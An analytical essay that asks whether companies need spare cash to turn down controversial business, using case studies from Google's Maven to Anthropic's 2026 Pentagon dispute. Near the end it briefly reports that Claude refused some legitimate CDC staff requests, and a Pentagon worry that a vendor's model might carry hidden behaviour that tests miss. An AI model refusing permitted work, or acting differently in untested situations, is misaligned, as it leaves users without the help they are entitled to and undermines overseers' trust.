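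In 2018 Google gave way to staff protests over Maven in about three months. This time it told staff that it "proudly" worked with the American military and would continue. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said staff had less influence because layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining position, and because Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which staff could use to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it.

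Turner was a persistent organiser of the protest inside Google. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and says senior managers insisted that Google would not cave. After the deal, by Turner's account, Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Turner responds to the argument about global competition by saying that Google can work with Western democracies to stay ahead of China without accepting every demand the Trump administration makes.

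### Why Google changed course

Money explains very little about why Google accepted the 2025 military contract. Even at its $200 million ceiling, the contract was worth only about 0.1% of the $185 billion that Google planned to spend on AI in 2026, so turning it down would hardly have affected those plans.

Staff pressure explains the 2018 decision much better. The affordability test adds up what a company loses by refusing, but Google also stood to lose something by accepting. If replacing a skilled engineer cost $500,000, replacing the dozen or so who resigned would have cost about $6 million, more than half a year's revenue from Maven as signed. Thousands more employees were unhappy. Google's reputation was also at risk. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, had warned colleagues in 2017 about what might happen if the media decided that Google was secretly building AI weapons.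 Dropping Maven may have cost Google nothing overall in the short run, in which case it didn't need slack to do it.

By 2025 Google had less to fear from its staff, which made the pledge easier to drop, and competition gave it a reason to do so. It had faced rivals before, and its sales team had called the bidding for Maven a "race among AI heavyweights". But OpenAI removed its own ban on military uses in 2024, and that November *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* (Hays, 2024) described an industry-wide rush for military contracts. Google changed its principles less than three months later. With so many willing suppliers, it could reason that refusing would only hand the work to a competitor, although that had also been true of Maven, which it gave up anyway.

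The government had also become a more dangerous customer to refuse. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" in early 2026, the department labelled it a supply chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google had far more business to lose. A 20% chance of losing 1% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue would have an expected cost of about $270 million, more than the contract's ceiling. Fear of retaliation may therefore help explain the terms Google accepted in April 2026, but it can't explain why Google dropped its pledge a year before the Anthropic dispute. It also doesn't mean Google couldn't afford to refuse, since its 2025 cash flow was about 600 times that expected cost.

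Google's leaders may have changed their minds less than their policy suggests. Google's defence sales team had hoped that Maven would grow, and Walker wrote in 2019 that the company was still exploring military work. The leaders probably wanted much of this business all along and gave some of it up when employee opposition made it too hard to keep.

Outside investors could not have forced either decision. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, its Class A shares one and its Class C shares none. Class B holders had about 61% of the votes with under 7% of the shares, based on the share counts in Alphabet's 2018 results. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, owned most of the Class B shares, which gave them just over half of all votes. They gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept their voting control, so they could have preserved the pledge in 2025 even if every other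 shareholder had wanted to drop it.

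## Small AI companies that turned away money they needed

Three companies much smaller than Google are a closer test of whether a company can refuse business or investment when it has no money to spare. Google had so much money that its decisions can't settle the question. Affectiva, which made software that reads emotions from faces, turned down an investor when it was nearly out of cash. Kairos, a face-recognition company, declined police business and replaced its chief executive a few months later. Clearpath Robotics ruled out autonomous weapons while it was selling robots to armed forces. Affectiva's refusal is the best evidence that a company can refuse without money to spare, though most of what is known about it comes from one of the founders.

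### Affectiva

Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard, two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Affectiva in 2009. In a March 2023 talk, transcribed in Moonshots and Mindsets' *moonshots ep49 rana el kaliouby ai ethics transcript* (2023), el Kaliouby recalled that they agreed at Picard's kitchen table to do nothing without people's explicit consent, which ruled out most surveillance.

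The promise was soon expensive to keep. In the same talk, el Kaliouby said that Affectiva almost ran out of money in 2011, when the venture arm of an intelligence agency offered to fund it if it focused on surveillance and security. She told the podcast host Ferriss (2020) that the offer was worth "almost $40 million". The Star's *How much all-seeing AI surveillance is too much?* (2018) describes the investor as a CIA-backed venture capital fund. In an interview for All Tech Is Human's *CHANGEMAKERS*, el Kaliouby called the offer "preliminary" and said she had worried about making payroll. The $40 million is therefore her recollection of an early proposal, and the final terms might have been quite different. She doesn't say how many months of cash were left.

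The offer was enormous for a company of this size, as figures from Global Venturing, Affectiva and The Boston Globe make clear.

| Date | Investors | Amount raised | As a share of $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First investors, among them Sweden's Wallenberg family | $2 million | 5% |
| July 2011 | Kantar (part of the advertising group WPP) and Myrian Capital | $5.7 million | 14% |
| August 2012 | Kleiner Perkins and Horizons Ventures | $12 million | 30% |
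| Total up to its sale in 2021 | All investors | over $50 million | over 125% |

El Kaliouby told Ferriss that after the refusal Affectiva raised less money, from investors who shared its vision. She probably meant the July 2011 round, which brought in about a seventh of what the fund had offered. Money was easier to find a year later, when Horizons, the venture fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, asked to invest even though Affectiva wasn't looking for funds.

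The refusal cost Affectiva less than $40 million, because the offer was an investment, not a sale. The company lost no existing revenue and kept the shares it would have given the fund. It also couldn't have spent the $40 million freely, since the fund wanted it spent on a surveillance business. But Affectiva risked closure. El Kaliouby said they didn't know whether they had an alternative, and that saying no could have meant the end of the company.

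Whether this case counts against the slack-resources hypothesis depends on whether affordability is judged in hindsight or by what the founders knew when they refused. Slack includes obtainable finance, and Affectiva proved able to obtain at least $5.7 million, so in hindsight it may have been able to afford the refusal. But the founders had almost no cash and no other offer they could rely on, so as far as they knew, they could not afford to refuse, and they did so anyway. They needed money soon afterwards and got it because advertisers had a use for the same software. A start-up whose only interested buyer was an intelligence agency would have had a much harder time.

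It's less clear who made the decision. El Kaliouby describes it as her own choice in some interviews and as a joint one in others, and The Star reports that she and her colleagues did some "soul-searching". She was not the chief executive in 2011; Dave Berman held that post when the Kantar round closed. In Warner's *Looking ahead*, an interview from around the time of her 2020 memoir, she says she took over only about four years earlier. She doesn't name anyone who wanted to accept the offer, and it's unclear how much the board disagreed, if at all.

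The investors who replaced the fund had their own plans for the technology. WPP noticed Affectiva after the company measured people's reactions to Super Bowl advertisements, then became an investor and one of its largest partners. WPP and Myrian each took a seat on the board. The founders had started from research to help people with autism, but Miller, summarising a magazine profile, said the company had essentially become a market-research tool after a new chief executive arrived and one founder was "forced out". Roland Berger's *Rana el Kaliouby's quest to make more humane technology* says only that Picard left in 2013. El Kaliouby told Warner that she asked for the top job because she came to feel that the company was on the wrong track and that she wasn't in control of it. Once she had the job, she tied her executives' bonuses partly to whether they put the company's ethical standards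 into practice.

Affectiva seems to have kept its promise. In 2020 el Kaliouby told Ferriss that the company had turned down "millions and millions" in government funding and business for surveillance and lie detection. The Swedish firm Smart Eye bought Affectiva in 2021 for $73.5 million. If its founder's account is right, a company with no market dominance and hardly any cash refused this money for about a decade and survived.

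### Kairos

Brian Brackeen founded Kairos in Miami in 2012. Under him, the company declined to supply Axon, which makes police body cameras, according to a June 2018 report cited by Biometric Update (2018). Biometric Update's *Kairos developing ‘Bias API’ to address unequal biometrics performance* says Kairos committed not to sell to police until it had fully addressed concerns about bias in its technology. In October 2018 the company replaced Brackeen with Melissa Doval, who had become its full-time finance chief in July, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami facial recognition company Kairos replaces Brian Brackeen as CEO*.

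The board said it removed Brackeen for wilful misconduct. According to Face2Face Africa, the board accused him of misleading shareholders and potential investors, misusing company funds and creating a tense place to work. Kairos then sued and said it was nearly broke. Brackeen denied the allegations and called his removal a coup. According to Biometric Update, he told reporters that the company was worth $120 million and that he had raised over $13 million for it.

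Brackeen also sued Kairos for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Kairos founder alleges pressure to sell facial recognition to law enforcement* reports his claim that the chairman, Steve O'Hara, cared less than he did about avoiding bias and pressed him to drop his opposition to police sales. Brackeen also said Kairos had withheld 34 weeks of his salary to improve its cash flow.

The evidence doesn't show whether Kairos fired its founder for refusing the police. The company removed him about four months after the report on Axon, which fits that explanation but fits the company's account just as well. If the unpaid weeks ran without a break until October, they began in February, so Kairos was short of cash before anyone reported the refusal. Brackeen had also expected a sale of digital tokens to raise close to $30 million by the end of September, and its status was unclear when he lost his job.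 Both explanations could be partly true, because directors who are worried about cash have more reason to resent a chief executive who turns customers away. The two sides settled in 2019 and dropped all their claims, so no court ruled on why he was fired.

Nobody seems to have published the value of the Axon deal, so we can't tell how much money Kairos gave up, in dollars or as a share of revenue. After Brackeen left, the company received a $4 million investment from E. Jay Saunders, a former telecoms executive who became executive chairman, according to the Miami Herald. O'Hara gave up the chair but stayed on the board. The investment filled a general gap in the company's finances, and there is no sign that it was making up for lost police sales in particular. It's also unclear whether Kairos sold to police under Doval, so there is no firm basis for saying whether the commitment was kept,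 narrowed or dropped.

Kairos therefore can't show that slack is necessary, but it illustrates how little a poor company's refusal may achieve if the person who made it can be replaced. Brackeen lost his job, whereas Google's founders had enough votes to keep a promise even if every other shareholder objected. Other companies could also easily serve Brackeen's customers. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) found American police departments still embracing the technology in 2025, years after several much larger vendors had faced the same choice.

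### Clearpath Robotics

On 13 August 2014 Clearpath, a company based in Kitchener, Canada, pledged not to make "weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop", meaning machines that could attack without a person deciding to. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* describes it as probably the first company to make such a pledge. Clearpath said it was putting its ethics ahead of "potential future revenue" and would keep working with its military clients. There seems to be no public estimate of that revenue, or record of a customer whose order it turned down.

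The company was small but apparently not desperate. The New Atlantis (2015) reported that it had about eighty employees and that its clients included several militaries and major defence contractors. HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies* expected the pledge to hurt its business prospects in the short term because it dealt so much with military customers. But Morley's *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, an interview with the co-founder who drafted the pledge, described a fast-growing firm with 100 employees. The pledge may even have helped the company, as Communitech's *So you want to build a billion-dollar company* judged it effective publicity.

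Clearpath kept the commitment for eight years and then widened it. In 2017, Gariepy joined other founders of AI and robotics companies in a public appeal to the United Nations (Clearpath Robotics, 2017). In October 2022, the company joined Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers in pledging not to put weapons on their robots, whether or not a person controls them (Fortune, 2022). This is a good record, but a company needs very little spare money to give up a product it wasn't selling while keeping its existing customers.

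### The refusals nobody hears about

Affectiva and Clearpath both survived, but that doesn't mean small companies usually do, because those that refuse money and then close tend to leave no record. Kairos's troubles became public largely because the two sides went to court.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how badly this can mislead. Let *s* be the share of refusing companies that survive, *a* the chance that a survivor's refusal becomes public, and *b* the same chance for a company that closes. Then:

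**survivors as a share of known refusals = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)**

Suppose 100 start-ups that are nearly out of money each refuse an offer, and only 10 survive. Half of the survivors tell the story, but only one of the 90 failures becomes public. The public then knows of six refusals, and five of those companies (83%) survived. If 50 of the 100 had survived instead, with the same chances of publicity, the figure would be about 98%. The true survival rate is five times higher in the second case, but the rate among known cases rises only from 83% to 98%, which is too small a difference to detect from two or three cases.

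Founders who accepted are also missing, since one who took the intelligence money in 2011 and built a surveillance product has little reason to discuss it on a podcast. If most founders in that position accepted, Affectiva was an exception, and the next start-up short of cash is likely to take the money.

The Affectiva example still stands, since one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that refusing *requires* dominance. But it is weaker because the account of the offer rests on el Kaliouby's word. The public funding records fit her story, but Affectiva's July 2011 announcement doesn't mention a refusal, and the detailed accounts come from years later. By 2020 she was promoting a memoir whose central theme was her struggle to build a humane technology company. That gave her a reason to stress the principle over more practical motives, though it doesn't make her account false, and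 the versions agree on the main points. She mentioned one practical motive herself in the 2023 talk, that the technology wasn't ready for surveillance. If Affectiva might not have been able to do the work, it gave up less by declining it.

Kairos is a clearer example of how such stories become more flattering over time. When the lawsuits ended, the joint statement from Kairos said that both sides had dropped all claims and agreed to part ways. When Brackeen returned in 2021 as chair of its scientific advisory board, the people he had fought with had left, and Kairos' *Algorithm bias* said the legal battle had "ended in Brackeen's favor". Black Enterprise's *Black Founder of Kairos Was Fired From His Company* repeated this and suggested that his refusal to sell to police may have led to the allegations against him. Someone who read only the later versions would think Kairos had punished its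 founder for his principles and then admitted its mistake.

The investors these companies turned down could supply better evidence. A fund that offered a hundred start-ups money on the same condition would know which ones refused, how much cash each had at the time, and how many were still in business two years later.

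## IBM, Amazon and Microsoft and customers in policing and surveillance

Two years after Kairos declined police business, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted their sales of face recognition in a single week. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against racist policing had spread across the United States. The three companies' promises are useful for testing whether rich companies refuse only what costs them almost nothing. They can't show whether a poorer company could have afforded the same promises, because all three companies were rich.

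### Three promises in one week

IBM was the first of the three companies to act. On 8 June its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), IBM would stop marketing, selling and updating these products but would support existing clients as needed. Krishna also opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He didn't define "general purpose", which left room for later disputes about what the commitment covered.

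On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using Rekognition. Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that campaigners called the pause a "public relations stunt". Congress passed no such rules within the year, and in 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely.

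Microsoft followed on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers refused | All | Police | US police departments |
| Duration | No end date | One year, then indefinite | Until a federal law exists |
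| Still allowed | Support for existing clients, narrower products | Anti-trafficking and missing-children work | Sales to everyone else |
| US police customers in June 2020 | Not public | Yes, number not public | None |

### What they gave up

None of the three published its revenue from face recognition. Microsoft's loss is the easiest to estimate because Smith said it had no American police departments as customers for the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). It therefore gave up only possible future sales.

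IBM probably lost very little by giving up facial recognition. A Morningstar analyst quoted in The Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* said it was a very small part of the company's business and expected hardly any financial effect. According to Verdict, it had never been especially profitable for IBM, which couldn't match its rivals' collections of images. The product also had a bad reputation. Consumer Reports describes a test in which IBM's software made errors on almost 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Quartz reports that IBM had already removed its face-detection tool from public sale in September 2019, so Krishna's letter announced the end of a withdrawal that was well under way.

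Amazon did have police customers. The American Civil Liberties Union exposed those sales in 2018 and campaigned against them for two years before the pause began (ACLU, 2020). But even Amazon was not a leading supplier. Little-known companies held most American police contracts, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. Clearview AI, a start-up, had about 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada.

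All three companies could easily afford to refuse police and surveillance customers. IBM had the weakest finances, with about $9 billion in cash and $63 billion of debt at the end of 2019, but its revenue that year was $77 billion. Amazon had about $55 billion in cash and securities, and Microsoft had about $137 billion by June 2020. None had a controlling shareholder who could have imposed or blocked the decision.

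### The cheap-refusal explanation

A sceptic would say that each company gave up something that earned it little and took credit for having principles. If so, the company with the least to lose should have made the broadest promise.

That is roughly what happened. IBM, which was weak in face recognition, withdrew a whole product line. Amazon, the only one of the three known to be selling to American police at the time, offered only a one-year pause. Microsoft fits less well, because it had no American police customers and still promised less than IBM did. It may have wanted to keep selling the same software to others, in which case what matters is a company's income from the whole product. Three cases are too few to settle this, and none of the companies has published its revenue from face recognition.

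The companies that did depend on police sales kept making them. Clearview, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient all told CNN (2020) that they would continue, and executives at several small vendors attributed their larger rivals' decisions to politics. They had an interest in saying so, but the vendors' own decision to keep selling is what we would expect if the larger companies refused because refusing cost them little.

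IBM had promised to back off facial recognition, but in 2023 it signed a £54.7 million ($69.8 million) contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that matches fingerprints and faces against government databases. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the project would begin with fingerprints, then add face matching for immigration, and finally for law enforcement. The contract is due to run until June 2028, according to BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023).

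IBM denied breaking its word. Its spokesman told Wilding that the system was not general-purpose, played no part in mass surveillance, and could not accept video, which police would normally need to pick out faces in a crowd. This defence is reasonable given the wording of Krishna's letter. A system built for one customer is arguably not general-purpose, and the letter never ruled out working for the police.

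The Home Office system is much harder to reconcile with what IBM said in September 2020, three months after Krishna's letter. IBM described "one-to-many" matching, which compares one photograph with a whole database, as the type of face recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. The Home Office system does one-to-many matching. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that no use of the technique is compatible with human rights law. Even without accepting his view, one can conclude that IBM had narrowed its commitment by 2023. The letter had also disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, according to TechSpot, which found no explanation.

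The contract is worth about $14 million a year, or 0.02% of IBM's 2023 revenue of roughly $62 billion, so IBM could easily have afforded to turn it down. The low cost of refusing therefore doesn't fully explain why companies refuse some contracts. In 2020, IBM's product was failing and there were protests across the country, but neither was true in 2023.

### Can a cheap exit change norms?

A refusal that costs a company nothing may still influence other companies. Joy Buolamwini, the MIT researcher who co-wrote the study of IBM's error rates, credited IBM with leading and urged others to follow, according to Consumer Reports. Amazon had resisted campaigners for two years, then halted police use of Rekognition two days after IBM's letter. But the protests could have moved both companies independently, and Amazon had other reasons to act. Its shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition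 two weeks earlier, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

Amazon's decision to extend its pause in 2021 is better evidence. The protests had died down and Congress had done nothing, so Amazon could have let the pause expire, but going back to police sales had perhaps become embarrassing. A spokeswoman told Wilding in 2023 that the pause was still in place, though she described it as covering only the face-comparison feature and only criminal investigations. Microsoft's ban was also still in force that year. Its website prohibited use of its face service "by or for state or local police in the US", wording that doesn't mention federal agencies or foreign police.

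The companies that supplied most of the market did not adopt the norm. Smith said at the start that the three companies' decisions would be less effective unless others made them too, as Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* reported. A federal law would have bound Clearview as well, which gives a company that has already stopped selling a good reason to ask for one.

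### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft had to decide what to do about a paying customer, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence agency and rough equivalent of America's National Security Agency. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the material to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Several sources insisted that the material had also saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

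Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. The company had reviewed its work for the Israeli military after complaints from staff and the public, and in May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Nine days after the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again.

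Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. An engineer interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, in May, and in August workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the company's headquarters. About a dozen employees lost their jobs or were arrested after protests, according to The New Arab. In July, sixty investors also asked Microsoft to review how it monitored customers who misuse AI, but together they held $80 million in shares, less than 0.003% of the company.

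On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including that the Israeli defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services that the unit used.

Microsoft otherwise continued to sell the ministry software, professional services, Azure and AI tools such as translation, and to help protect Israel from cyberattacks, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026. In August 2026, the protesters were still asking Microsoft to end all its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

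Unit 8200 seems to have lost little. Intelligence sources in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* said the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon, which was refusing to provide face comparison to US police at the time, didn't respond to a request for comment. If the sources are right, the data had been gone for more than a month when Microsoft disabled the storage.

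### Exposure or spare cash?

In documents from 2023, Microsoft forecast that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If that means $200 million to $900 million, it comes to $40 million to $180 million a year, or 0.01% to 0.06% of the company's $282 billion revenue in the year to June 2025. The actual loss may be smaller, since this was a forecast and the customer was already leaving.

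Retaliation is harder to measure. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) says that Microsoft's image in Israel is at a low and that the finance ministry decided in 2026 to replace Microsoft's Office software with Google's. But Microsoft had also lost Nimbus, Israel's main government cloud contract, to Amazon and Google, and ministries were moving their systems to those two companies. Globes doesn't say that the finance ministry was punishing Microsoft, and the ministry may just have been following the others.

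Microsoft could have afforded all this just as easily in May 2025, when it left the services running, so its finances can't explain why it acted in September. The newspaper investigation published in between offers an explanation, and Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting.

Smith's explanation is that Microsoft learned things from the investigation that it could not have found out for itself, because it doesn't read its customers' content. Another possibility is that managers already knew enough and acted once the public knew too. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard about the audio files and the shortage of storage, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft said it had been unaware of the surveillance.

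One weakness in Smith's account is that the second review didn't look at the customer's data either. It relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and internal documents, most of which must have existed in May. The first review instead examined whether the technology had harmed people in Gaza, and there was no precise allegation to check, so its failure may have been honest. But a company that wanted to know whether an intelligence agency was breaking its terms could have found much of the evidence in its own files.

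Legal risk may have added to the pressure on Microsoft. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Staff protest had forced Google out of Project Maven in 2018, but at Microsoft it had not been enough on its own. Employees had been objecting well before August, and their objections had led to a review that cleared the company.

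Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts and given employees an anonymous way to report misuse. Its rivals were under less pressure to act. After the cut-off, the digital-rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon again to ask how they were meeting their human rights promises. Neither gave a substantive answer, though both could easily have afforded to lose a customer of this size.

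## Anthropic, its Chinese-owned customers and the Pentagon

Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and in February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude. The Chinese-owned customers probably brought in more revenue than the Pentagon contract, but they had little power to retaliate. The Pentagon had a lot of power to do so, and it tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that works for the American military.

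### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic didn't offer Claude in China, but a Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic ended this in September 2025 by barring any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, wherever the organisation operates. The rule also covers countries such as Russia, but most of the lost sales were presumably to Chinese-owned companies.

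In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), put the forgone revenue at "several hundred million dollars". He didn't say what period this covered or how Anthropic had calculated it. He also described the customers as firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, although the rule depends on who owns a company, not on its politics.

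Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $5 billion when it announced the ban. If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million a year, the company gave up 6% to 10% of its sales. That is a much larger share than Google would have lost by giving up the JEDI cloud contract (0.73% at most) or Microsoft by cutting off Unit 8200 (0.06% at most). Anthropic could afford the loss, having announced a $13 billion funding round the same week.

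Critics of the ban can point out that it also served Anthropic's interests. A rival can train its own model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for the ban. Refusing to sell to companies that might copy the product is ordinary commercial caution. The ban also suited Anthropic's politics, because the company was lobbying Washington for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and continuing to sell Claude to Chinese-owned firms would have looked inconsistent. Amodei later used the ban to show that Anthropic was patriotic, in the same statement that turned down the Pentagon.

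These motives make the ban weaker evidence of principle, but it still cost Anthropic sales immediately, while any benefit from slowing its competitors was uncertain and would come later. Amodei claimed only that the decision went against the company's "short-term interest", which leaves room for a long-term gain. Waddock and Graves would have called a decision that brought such a gain good management.

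The refused customers could do little to retaliate. Anthropic had no official business in China for the Chinese government to take away, and its other customers had no reason to leave. The ban therefore cost Anthropic little more than the forgone profit. Amodei was still defending the policy in February 2026, so Anthropic had held to it for at least five months. However, outsiders can't easily check how well the company detects hidden owners.

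### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of how the relationship broke down is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's July 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million and was to run for two years.

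Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for these customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. However, Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule.

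Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, since agencies can buy Americans' data without a warrant. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current AI too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. The surveillance limit is therefore a matter of principle, while Anthropic could later drop the weapons limit without contradicting itself.

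Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

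Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

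### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth complained mainly that a private company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He thought those decisions belonged to the president and, through him, to the voters. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence officials also thought the limits were unnecessary because the uses they covered were already illegal. Amodei disagreed, at least about surveillance that relies on purchased data.

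Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, gave the more practical reasons. He recalled that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer might not have time for that during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other say in operations. The offer of exceptions would have made the limits more flexible, but a general might reasonably worry about depending on a company's permission.

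Michael also cited the American operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. By his account, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the company would keep its software running. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that his company had no objection to that use. No public record shows exactly what the executive asked, so we can't tell whether the question was about ethics or about whether Claude could do the job.

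Michael's third worry was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government did not rebut this, but made a better argument, that Anthropic could build its own policy judgments into the next version before delivering it. The Pentagon tests each new version, but such tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

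*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Claude had also refused some tasks from government users. In one case, the ordinary commercial model rejected some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that Anthropic caused it on purpose.

Finally, officials no longer trusted the company. Michael accused Anthropic of using confidential talks for publicity and of growing hostile in the press. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reports that Amodei's statement infuriated defence officials. They thought he was appealing to engineers at rival companies, who might then oppose military work too. After the breakdown, a memo leaked in which Amodei told staff that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just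 straight up lies". He apologised for its tone.

Most of these are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Amodei had offered to help it do. They are much weaker reasons to stop a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude for its accounts. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

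### Two courts

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The first law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Anthropic challenged the label under that law before Judge Lin, along with the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online. She suspended the label and the orders on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly every claim.

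Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. In his memo, Michael gave the company's conduct in the press as a reason for treating it as a risk, and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post. Other government actions were also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national defence. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here." The law required the Pentagon to consider milder measures, but nothing in the record showed that it had. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first.

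The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which was less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, referring to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider on 3 June (MLex, *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination*, 2026).

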